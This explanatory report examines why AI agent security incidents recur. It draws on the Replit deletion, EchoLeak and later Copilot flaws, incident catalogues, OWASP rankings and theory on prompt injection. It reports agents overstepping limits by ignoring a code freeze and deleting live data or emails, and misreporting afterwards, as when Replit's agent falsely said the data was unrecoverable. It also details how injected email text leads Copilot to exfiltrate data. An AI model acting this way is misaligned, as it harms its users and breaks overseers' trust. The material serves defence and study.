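# Why AI security incidents keep recurring: the explanations and the evidence for each

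## The incidents and the explanations offered for them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to produce text, chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool is anything the agent can call to get information or take an action, such as a shell for running commands, a mailbox, a browser or a payment service. Companies use agents to write software, answer email and manage cloud servers, and these agents keep having security failures that resemble earlier ones. For example, coding agents delete live databases, and office assistants send private documents to people who email them the right text. Vendors, engineers and researchers explain this differently, and each explanation implies a different fix.

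In AI security, an "incident" can mean either that an AI system caused harm or that somebody showed the system would let an attacker reach a goal. Two well-known cases from the summer of 2025, one of each kind, introduce most of the terms in the debate.

### The Replit deletion and EchoLeak

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin described in plain language what the application should do, and the agent wrote and ran the code. After nine days, the agent deleted the production database, which held live data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a live system, and that the agent made changes anyway. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and Lemkin's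 instructions to leave things alone had included eleven warnings in capital letters.

The agent then wrote that nobody could recover the data, but Lemkin restored it. The agent also wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. News stories repeated this explanation, but it is poor evidence of why the agent ran the commands, since the agent had just been wrong about the backups.

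The Replit deletion involved no attacker. A bad command led to a loss because of the agent's permissions, meaning what its accounts and credentials allowed it to read, change, send or spend. Replit at that time gave an application one database for both development and live use, so an agent doing development work could alter customers' data. SaaStr called this the biggest of five problems and conceded that it had never suspected the arrangement. Sharing the database in this way violated least privilege, a long-standing rule in security engineering that a program should have only the permissions its task needs.

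EchoLeak did involve an attack, though not a criminal one. Researchers at the company Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email and files to answer questions. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as ordinary business prose. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model follows the instructions, placing confidential details inside a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically contacts that address to load an image, which sends the details to the attacker. Microsoft had a classifier for hostile instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved sites, but each had a gap.

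This kind of attack is a prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it has received, against the wishes of its user or developer. The injection is indirect when the text is in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker does not need access to the agent. Aim Security called EchoLeak "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything, although they did have to ask Copilot a question.

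The two systems differed in what they could do. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something. Replit's agent had both kinds. Copilot could not send an email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, but data still left the company because the software that displayed Copilot's answers would fetch pictures from the internet. A list of an agent's official tools can therefore understate what the agent can cause to happen.

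The two incidents also differed in who was harmed. Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public in June. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE, a public identifier for a known software vulnerability, and found no evidence that anyone had used it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) opens its catalogue of agent failures with these two incidents and classifies them differently. It counts the Replit deletion as harm in the wild, meaning harm that a real person or organisation suffered. It counts EchoLeak as a demonstrated attack, meaning one that researchers carried out on a real product without a real victim, even though Reddy and Gujral's paper has "real-world" in its title.

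Some catalogues don't distinguish demonstrated attacks from attacks that caused harm. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in a news monitor with AI-written labels, covers a later Copilot flaw that researchers had demonstrated. Its label classifies the event as an incident, treating the demonstration as a sign of "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm", although the company that found the flaw had seen no sign of anyone exploiting it. A reader who trusted such labels would conclude that the attacks researchers like to demonstrate are also the ones that have harmed people, which is disputed.

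### Two kinds of recurrence

"Recur" can mean that the same mechanism returns in different products, or that it returns in an organisation that had already fixed it.

Deletions show clearly that similar incidents occur in different products. A few days after the Replit case, Vanlightly, who writes a software blog, found a report that Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, had deleted another user's files. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes later cases. In one, Anthropic's Claude Code ran a command that removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community. In another, an assistant called OpenClaw was told only to suggest which emails to delete, but it lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation, and it deleted more than 200 emails.

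Leaks of this kind have a longer history than the publicity around EchoLeak implied. Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first known case in which prompt injection extracted concrete data from a production system. On the day of the disclosure, the programmer Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, described it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. It may well have been new that an email alone could start the attack, with no click from the victim, but models were already known to follow a stranger's text and put private data into a web address.

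Microsoft's Copilot products are the best-documented case of the same mechanism recurring within one organisation. After EchoLeak, the data security company Varonis found three more flaws, which it calls Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. Varonis' *CoSnitch* describes a common pattern, in which one click on a legitimate-looking link is enough for the attack to work. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three further zero-click routes from an email to stolen data.

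| Flaw | Product | What the victim had to do | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Click a link | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Click a link | By June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal and 365 Copilot | Click a link | August 2026 |
| ReLeak (three routes) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Not open or click the email | By December 2026 |

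The dates and products in this sequence support a weaker conclusion than that of The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, which said after SearchLeak that each attack had got past protections the previous fix was supposed to establish. Reprompt was a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, where the EchoLeak repair may never have applied. Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, a month before the Reprompt patch, so CoSnitch cannot show that this patch failed. ReLeak is stronger evidence because it affected the same product as EchoLeak, also started with an email from outside, and came to light a year and a half after the repair. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, the team that exposed ReLeak had also exposed EchoLeak, knew of no affected customers, and judged that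 "too little progress has been made."

Whether two incidents share a mechanism also depends on how specifically one describes it. Every incident fits a description as broad as "the model did something unwanted", while very few share one as narrow as "the filter missed a certain way of writing links". A useful description follows the steps from trigger to harm. Described this way, EchoLeak and SearchLeak have similar mechanisms. In both, outside text reached the model, the model put private data into a web address, and a Microsoft service on the approved list (Teams in EchoLeak, Bing in SearchLeak) passed the request on to the attacker. The entry points and the particular gaps differed.

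Microsoft closed those gaps one at a time. Reddy and Gujral note, for example, that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Replit changed more. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the platform would automatically separate development and production databases, and Replit's current documentation describes an agent that reads live data only through a read-only copy. But these changes protect only Replit's customers, and they don't make the agent obey a freeze. Replit also promised a planning-only mode, in which the agent can talk but cannot change code. SaaStr observed that even this mode would not truly enforce a freeze.

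An explanation of why incidents recur therefore has to identify a cause that remains after a single flaw is fixed. An incomplete link filter explains part of EchoLeak but none of ReLeak. Replit's use of one database for two purposes explains the loss at SaaStr but not the deletion of a Gemini CLI user's files.

### What each explanation predicts

The security industry usually attributes the incidents to prompt injection. In 2025 OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, put it first among the threats to applications built on language models. Willison traces it to the way models process all text together, regardless of its source. If prompt injection is the main cause, attacks should keep returning in new wording wherever an agent reads text that outsiders can write, and a reliable defence against injected text should prevent most incidents.

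SaaStr blames broad permissions, and Reddy and Gujral partly agree. If they are right, the damage in an incident should depend on what the agent could reach, whether or not an attacker was involved, and narrower permissions should reduce harm even if the model errs as often as before. SearchLeak fits the first prediction because it exposed whatever the signed-in user had permission to see, including one-time login codes in the inbox.

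Wang and colleagues argue that harm in practice has come mostly from agents' own mistakes. While carrying out its task, an agent meets a hazard, a feature of its environment that makes an ordinary action harmful, such as a test suite that runs on the live database. If this is right, we should see losses with no hostile text anywhere in the record, similar errors from competing companies' models, and little benefit from filters that look for injected instructions.

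Another view is that much of the problem is ordinary insecure software. SearchLeak combined a prompt injection with two kinds of web flaw that developers had known about for years, and The Next Web wrote that the injection makes such old flaws dangerous again. If this view is right, investigators should keep finding familiar bugs between the attack and the harm, and standard security engineering should be able to prevent the harm without changing the model.

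Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, point to immature evaluation. A test containing only attackers' instructions cannot catch a failure that nobody provoked. If this explanation is right, agents should pass their tests and then fail in situations the tests leave out.

Both of these research groups complain about incident reporting. Wang and colleagues write that a typical report gives the outcome but seldom the mechanism, and Kumar and colleagues hope that a shared record will let engineers learn from failures that would otherwise stay isolated. If incidents recur because information is missing, companies should be repeating mistakes that others have already made, and failures with a detailed public account should recur less often than those without one.

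The rapid deployment explanation is that companies release agents before the controls are ready. The Next Web criticizes Microsoft for this, writing that Copilot's expansion exposes new areas faster than the guardrails can cover them. If haste were the cause, the failures would be ones with well-known remedies, and they would be concentrated among the companies that moved fastest. One such remedy is separating development from live data, which Replit did only after the deletion.

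Another explanation is that counts rise because more people use agents and more people publish what goes wrong. Kumar and colleagues warn that the numbers in their catalogue reflect who publishes, and that adoption and press attention change from year to year. Totals could therefore rise even if the failure rate per task stayed level or fell. This would explain the growth in recorded incidents and some of the repetition, since an unchanged fault shows up more often under heavier use, but it would not explain why the fault persists.

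### Why several explanations can be true at once

These explanations can all be true at once, because a single incident may need several causes. Wang and colleagues list three conditions that combined at Replit: a standing rule against changes, a task that seemed to require a change to the database, and credentials for live data. The data would have survived if the agent had kept to the rule, or if it had broken the rule with credentials for a test copy only. The agent's mistake and its permissions were both necessary for the deletion, so the facts don't determine which of them really caused it.

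Willison similarly describes leaks like EchoLeak as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Reliably removing any one of these would stop the attack. People can therefore agree on every step of what happened in EchoLeak while disagreeing on whether to call it a problem of prompt injection, permissions or a badly chosen list of approved sites.

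A root cause is a condition without which, in the classifier's judgment, an incident would not have happened. When several conditions meet that test, the classifier needs a rule for choosing among them. Wang and colleagues choose the cause closest to the agent's decision. Choosing the condition easiest to repair might put the Replit deletion under permissions instead. Attributing some share of a catalogue's incidents to prompt injection therefore does not rule out a role for permissions in those incidents.

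Injection, permissions, agents' mistakes and ordinary bugs are conditions present in the incident itself, while the explanations based on weak tests, thin reports and haste concern why nobody had removed those conditions beforehand. Evidence that an injected email started a leak therefore does not count against the view that the company had released its assistant too soon. Separating the effects of conditions within an incident requires changing one, holding the others fixed and seeing whether the harm still occurs. Testing the claims about weak tests, thin reports and haste requires comparisons between organisations or periods, which are much harder to arrange.

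## What catalogues of incidents show

If prompt injection causes most agent security incidents, it should account for most of the cases in a large collection of them. Several groups have built such collections. Prompt injection is the largest cause in some and barely appears in others, mainly because some include researchers' demonstrations as well as real losses.

### How a catalogue is built

To build the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability databases, company disclosures, threat reports, legal records and the press, and found 602 candidate incidents. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to search for incidents for their project, ROGUE-AI. Over six rounds, the agents collected 253 incidents that first became public between January 2025 and October 2026.

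The same event often appears in several places, so Kumar and colleagues next looked for duplicates by checking for shared identifiers, shared quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Under their rules, a malware campaign gets one record no matter how many people downloaded the malware, and a flaw that a researcher found but nobody exploited also gets one record.

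The registry requires a working link and a word-for-word quotation that supports the entry. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this establishes only that a source made the claim. ROGUE-AI's agents compared each record with the most detailed account they could open, such as a company's own investigation or a security advisory. They confirmed 168 of the 253 records as written and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. They left 7 unconfirmed and found that 2 conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

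The last step, labelling, involves the most judgement. One curator labelled the registry, and a second person reviewed every record with those labels in view, so the registry has no measure of how often two people would independently agree. For ROGUE-AI, models from Anthropic and Google labelled each incident separately, and an OpenAI model settled the 134 incidents on which they differed. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It ranged from 0.65, on whether an agent's decision caused the harm, to 0.88, on who the adversary was. One of the researchers also read 30 incidents and agreed with the final labels for adversary and root cause in all of them. This check matters because the models often labelled incidents involving their own makers' products. Anthropic's products appear in 53 incidents and OpenAI's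 in 50.

### Demonstrations and real harm in the registry

Kumar and colleagues sort their records by how each event came to light. Their "in the wild" class covers attacks by real adversaries, whether or not they succeeded. "Safety failure" covers events that no adversary triggered. "Responsible disclosure" covers product flaws reported so that the vendor could fix them, and "research demonstration" covers researchers' own tests. A separate label records whether a real party suffered harm.

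| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All | 487 | 184 (38%) |

The overall share of records with harm, 38%, depends on how much researchers publish. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 of the records but only 5 of the harms. If researchers had published half as many, the share would have been about 53%, even though agents would have been no more dangerous.

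A single publisher can noticeably change the share of records that involve realised harm. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involve realised harm. Embrace the Red, an independent security research site, is the first source for 75 of the 336, none of which involve realised harm. Without that site's records, the share with harm rises to 31%, and without records from the ten largest sources it rises to 40%.

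The same problem affects the apparent evidence that autonomy is dangerous. Among the 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of those involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. But most of the assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, which almost never involve harm, while more than half of the records on fully autonomous systems are real attacks or safety failures. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of record types, and got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may still increase harm, but the raw percentages cannot establish that it does.

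The registry's 92 safety failures are its clearest evidence that attacks do not explain every incident. They include destructive shell commands and posts that an agent published without being asked. However, the full registry also covers physical machines that do not use generative AI, and 43 of its 44 records of such machines involve harm. Of the 336 records of generative systems that acted, 38 are safety failures, and 34 of those caused harm.

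### Causes in the ROGUE-AI catalogue

Wang and colleagues analyzed 199 of their 244 verified incidents, keeping only those in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm. They also excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases where an agent did what a malicious owner wanted. Of the 199, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 72 caused harm in the wild, 28 come from companies' evaluations of their own models, and 10 are attack campaigns described in threat reports.

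Demonstrated attacks and real-world harm have almost entirely different causes. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, and 62 of those 72 involved no attacker.

| Root cause | What the agent did | All 199 incidents | The 72 with harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Followed text from an outside source, as in prompt injection | 82 | 2 |
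| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step without the approval or limit a person would need | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Left its assigned scope to reach its goal | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule | 8 | 7 |

Malicious or altered tools and packages account for another 21 of the 199 incidents. Prompt injection is the most common cause in the catalogue, at 41% of incidents, but one of the least common among the incidents that harmed somebody.

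The finding about attackers is more reliable than the breakdown by cause. Wang and colleagues had a model relabel the 72 incidents without access to the earlier labels. Its labels matched the earlier ones on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases and on the root cause in 55. Even if all six incidents with conflicting attacker labels did involve an attacker, 56 of the 72 would still have none.

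The figure for unchecked authority is also a minimum, because under the labelling guide labellers could choose that cause only when no other fitted. The table therefore cannot show how many of these losses narrower permissions would have prevented.

The registry has 81 harmful records in which a generative system acted. Of these, 44 are attacks in the wild, 34 are safety failures and 3 came from disclosures or demonstrations. The safety failures, which involved no adversary, make up 42% of these harmful records, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI.

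Differences in scope probably explain much of this gap. ROGUE-AI excludes malicious owners and groups campaigns known from threat reports separately, while the registry has a category for misuse and uses threat reports as a source. The registry also covers attacks other than prompt injection, including malicious components and conventional software vulnerabilities. Both catalogues support the claim that a large part of the recorded harm involved no attacker, so filters for hostile instructions could not have prevented it. Only ROGUE-AI supports the stronger claim that most of the recorded harm involved no attacker.

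Bug reports about coding agents show a similar pattern to ROGUE-AI. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), Hasan and Biswas studied 547 confirmed safety failures that users reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code and track bugs. Hasan and Biswas found these failures among 16,586 reports, according to Wang and colleagues. They conclude that the most consequential failures happened during ordinary tasks, and attribute them to agents misapplying instructions, knowing too little about their surroundings, and putting the appearance of success ahead of correct work. But users file bug reports when a tool misbehaves, and researchers usually report exploitable flaws privately to the vendor, so these reports would probably include few attacks even if attacks were common.

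### Why real prompt injections may be missing

Some prompt injections probably never reach any catalogue. Of the 76 that researchers demonstrated, 44 disclosed data. Among the 72 incidents that caused real harm, data loss was the most common result, with 32 cases, and only 10 involved disclosure. People notice when a database disappears but may never notice a leak like EchoLeak. The 72 incidents include 2 prompt injections, which were counted because somebody detected them, traced them to an agent and made them public.

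Attackers may also have had little reason to use the technique so far. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) write that research on attacking AI is extensive but documented attacks in operation are relatively few. They cite studies showing that attackers overwhelmingly preferred cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software packages. On this view, the low count is accurate but could change quickly if injecting an agent became the cheapest way into a company.

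The catalogues would show the same low count whether leaks went undetected or attackers were uninterested. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to search the records of deployed agents for injected text and for signs that the agents followed it.

### OWASP's two reports

OWASP published two reports in 2026 that seem to disagree about prompt injection. The more alarming claim comes from press coverage of the June report, in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The article supports this headline by reporting that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of risks for agents. But a technique could be relevant to all ten categories and still cause few incidents, so this count doesn't show what share of failures prompt injection causes.

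The article also reports 57 security advisories for the workflow tool n8n and 22 for Claude Code. An advisory notifies users of a flaw in the software, whether or not anyone has exploited it. A project that looks for and publishes its own flaws will have more advisories than one that does neither.

Several of the article's main examples are not prompt injections. Two are attacks through software that users had chosen to trust. In March 2026 an attacker used a stolen publishing token to put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks depend on, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in three hours. The publisher of another package, postmark-mcp, released fifteen harmless versions before adding a line of code that sent data out. Another example, the Replit deletion, involved no attacker.

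OWASP describes its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* as a practical guide to securing and governing autonomous systems. According to Help Net Security's summary, the guide argues in its discussion of Replit that the permissions that let an agent delete a database by mistake are the same ones an attacker would exploit through an injection. A company that limits those permissions therefore protects itself in both cases, and does not need to know which is more common.

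In August OWASP updated its ranking of risks for applications built on language models, and for the first time it compared practitioners' votes with recorded incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and automatic classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 to sort them. The votes determined three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents one quarter. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, and it stayed first in the final ranking. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

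OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This could be true, since a well-defended risk can cause few losses and still deserve its budget. But the incident data cannot confirm it, because the count could also be low if defences were poor and attackers were busy elsewhere. Researchers' frequent success is also some evidence against it. All 76 injections demonstrated in ROGUE-AI worked on real products, although it includes only successes and so doesn't show how many attempts failed.

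The August data give more support to other explanations. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that misinformation (wrong but convincing model output) ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. OWASP is concerned that a wrong answer becomes a wrong action once software acts on it. "Excessive agency", which covers unnecessary functions, permissions and autonomy, rose from sixth place to third, and both votes and incidents supported the rise. However, the ranking covers all language-model applications, including chatbots that only produce text, so its proportions may not hold for agents.

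Many of the people who produce and interpret these figures have a commercial interest in them. ReversingLabs and Invicti sell security software, and many of OWASP's voters work in defending such systems. Kumar and colleagues disclose their employer's agent-security business as a conflict of interest that bears on how they collected and labelled records. They also use the registry to generate test scenarios for agents, so a finding that existing tests miss many real failures benefits that business. This doesn't make their counts wrong, and they published tests of how much one source affects their results.

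### Growth without a denominator

The ROGUE-AI catalogue lists 63 eligible incidents for 2025 and 136 for the first ten months of 2026. Most of the increase came from incidents without an attacker. If November and December resemble the rest of the year, the 2026 total will be about 163.

| Incidents | 2025 | January to October 2026 | 2026 at an annual rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an attacker | 13 | 77 | 92 | 7.1 times |
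| With an attacker | 50 | 59 | 71 | 1.4 times |
| All | 63 | 136 | 163 | 2.6 times |

It would be easy to conclude that agents became seven times as likely to cause harm by mistake. The number of incidents in a catalogue, however, is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = tasks agents performed × chance of an incident per task × share of incidents that the catalogue captures

Only the left-hand side, the catalogue's count, is known, and it is equally consistent with a steady chance of an incident per task and with a much higher one. If, for illustration, agents performed four times as many tasks in 2026 and the share of incidents reaching the catalogue rose by 80%, the count would rise 7.2-fold from those changes alone, so the chance per task would have stayed about the same. If use had only doubled and the captured share had not changed, the chance per task would have risen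 about three and a half times.

Comparing the two kinds of incident does not solve this, because greater use need not increase both equally. Of the 109 incidents with an attacker, 88 are researchers' demonstrations, and their number depends on how many researchers are looking and what they choose to publish, so it would not necessarily rise in proportion to the number of users. The much faster growth of incidents without an attacker therefore does not by itself show that agents are making more mistakes.

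Several details also suggest that reporting changed. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 62 harmed somebody in the wild. Subtracting the other groups shows that 27 of the remaining 28 came from AI companies' own evaluations, which the public hears about only when a company discloses them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a vendor's incident count reflects the size and openness of its user base. Searches in 2026 probably also found that year's stories more easily than older ones.

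It is therefore plausible that incident counts are rising because agents are used more widely and their failures are reported more often. But the catalogues cannot prove this either, because they would look much the same if agents had become more careless. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how many tasks agents performed each year and what share of their failures was reported.

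Other collections have the same limitation. Pustozerova and colleagues plot incidents from the OECD's monitor and report that the number is growing and that a large fraction involve language models and agents. The monitor groups news stories and includes hazards as well as actual harm, so its count also rises when journalists cover agents more. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its scope and was deceptive in some way. Because METR selected cases for deliberate misconduct, the list cannot show whether it is more or less common than honest mistakes.

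No single collection is close to complete, either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two general repositories of AI incidents. Only six incidents with "agent" in the title appeared in both, out of 20 in one repository and 16 in the other. The paper's own search of the repositories found 695 relevant incidents, but a random sample of 280 entries that the search had passed over contained 23 more. At that rate, the search missed nearly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of the relevant incidents in the repositories, not counting events that neither repository had recorded.

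Aviation safety researchers have worked with the same kind of data for decades. NASA runs a voluntary system for reporting dangerous events in flight, and Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA warns against using it to estimate how often such events happen or whether they are becoming more frequent. Pilots' reports are valuable because they describe how things went wrong. Incident catalogues for agents can be useful in the same way, but their descriptions still lack detail. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources do not show whether a safeguard held or failed. All 487 records list the access that the agent's tools gave it as unknown, so researchers cannot use the registry to test whether broader permissions led to greater harm.

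## Why models obey text they read, and why permissions decide the damage

Security researchers offer an explanation, independent of incident counts, for why the same kinds of failure return after vendors fix them. A language model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is reading, and an agent uses its own permissions to carry out whichever instructions it follows. A fix that changes neither of these facts leaves the agent open to further attacks.

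### One sequence of tokens

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The assistant's software gives the model one text, made up of the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by the employee's request. The model outputs a tool call, the software fetches the messages and adds them to the end of the text, and the model processes the whole text again.

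The software splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses a table to convert each one into a list of numbers. The table is the same for every source, so the word "forward" gets the same numbers whether the developer, the employee or a stranger wrote it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared leaked and published system prompts with ordinary chat messages. Between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on how the model splits text.

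The model then passes the numbers through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers at one position by mixing in information from other positions. At the position where the model is about to write its next token, the update has two parts:

update = weighted sum over trusted tokens + weighted sum over untrusted tokens

The assistant could not summarise the emails if the second part were zero. A stranger's words therefore enter the calculation that produces the next token, including when that token is part of a tool call.

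Developers mark where each source begins and ends, but the markers sit in the same sequence as everything else, so an outsider can imitate them. Software can strip exact copies of the markers, but models also accept rough ones. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested forged records hidden inside structured data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepted between 36% and 43% of them with each of the five kinds of punctuation tested. A conventional parser, which follows fixed rules, would have treated none of the five as a real boundary.

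Developers also train models to rank their sources, with the system prompt above the user and the user above retrieved text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this training is weaker than a rule in code. Many processors can mark a region of memory as non-executable and will then not run anything an attacker writes there. A model trained never to do something, however, avoids it only with some probability, which changes with the input and the surrounding text. Even if a trained check is right 99% of the time, attackers can search for inputs on which it fails.

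Training a model to ignore every instruction in retrieved text wouldn't work, because agents need some of them, such as those in a tool's documentation. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise a software issue. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and reads that too, as the user would probably want. Whether an extra step like this is helpful or hostile depends on who wrote the text that prompted it and how far the step departs from the task.

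### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL, the language in which programs query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into the middle of a command. If the text contains the right punctuation, the database treats the rest of it as a command and runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank in it, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's text goes into the blank, so nothing in the text can become a command.

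Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection in 2022 because both mix trusted and untrusted content. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues there that the comparison leads developers to expect an equivalent fix. A database handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce because inside it, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

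*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference between SQL injection and prompt injection to grammar. SQL has a formal grammar, so a parser can separate a command from a value. English has no such grammar, so "please forward this to accounts" may be an order or a quotation of one. The researchers, who work at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools for agents, also draw a more hopeful lesson from SQL injection, which was solved by imposing a structure from outside rather than by recognising malicious queries.

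SQL injection also shows how long a problem can recur after people understand it. By David C's account, researchers first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL but few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. David C expects a similar wave if companies build language models into most of their software products without designing them to withstand injection.

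This argument applies to current models, and designs could change. Pant and colleagues point to ASIDE, an experimental design that uses different numbers to represent instructions and data, starting at the first layer. The difference labels text as instruction or data, and an outsider could not forge that label by typing. But the later layers would still have to learn how to use the label, so some of the protection would again depend on training.

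### What the impossibility proofs assume

David C says only that injection may never be fully preventable. Two papers from 2026 attempt to prove something stronger.

Pant and colleagues start from a property they call semantic-faithful control. If two pieces of outside text have the same meaning, the model should make the same decisions about refusing, calling tools and writing to memory. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

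- Trusted and untrusted text pass through the same layers.
- No tamper-proof mechanism keeps the two apart.
- The model's decisions come out of those shared layers.
- People can reword a text in practically endless ways, while training covers a finite number of them.

Under these assumptions, training cannot guarantee the property. Part of the proof concerns how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text using the model's internal numbers. If the two are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

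error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance. It is 0 when both kinds of text produce the same distribution of internal numbers and 1 when the distributions don't overlap at all. A distance of 0.98 would leave an error rate of 1%.

Pant and colleagues conclude that perfect prevention is impossible within such models, but their argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A model that behaves correctly on a finite set of examples may fail on others, but it need not. A model could also have semantic-faithful control without resisting injection, by obeying every injected instruction however it was worded. The researchers tried five attacks on each of two small open models, and both models refused all five.

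*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter that rewrites prompts before the model reads them cannot give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every result strictly safe all at once. If prompts are arranged in a line from safe to increasingly dangerous, a filter with the first two properties leaves every prompt below the danger threshold unchanged. Because similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt exactly at the threshold unchanged, and that prompt is not strictly safe. The theorem has been verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

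The theorem assumes that prompts form a continuous space without gaps. By itself, it guarantees only that a borderline prompt gets through. The guarantee extends to clearly unsafe prompts only if danger also rises steeply enough near the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues exclude training, changes to the model's design, checks on its output, and filters that block a prompt outright. Neither paper's result rules out a separate program that decides which tool calls to allow.

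### The confused deputy

Programs misused their permissions on behalf of outsiders long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

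The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from two sources, the user and its own licence, and it had no way to specify which it was using. The code was correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. An assistant can become unsafe in the same way when a company connects it to a new mailbox or database, even if nobody changes the model.

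The attempted repairs Hardy describes resemble the later history of Copilot. Each new exception that let programs open files created security holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators.

Hardy's solution was capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging file. The user could supply a ticket for the billing file only if they already had one.

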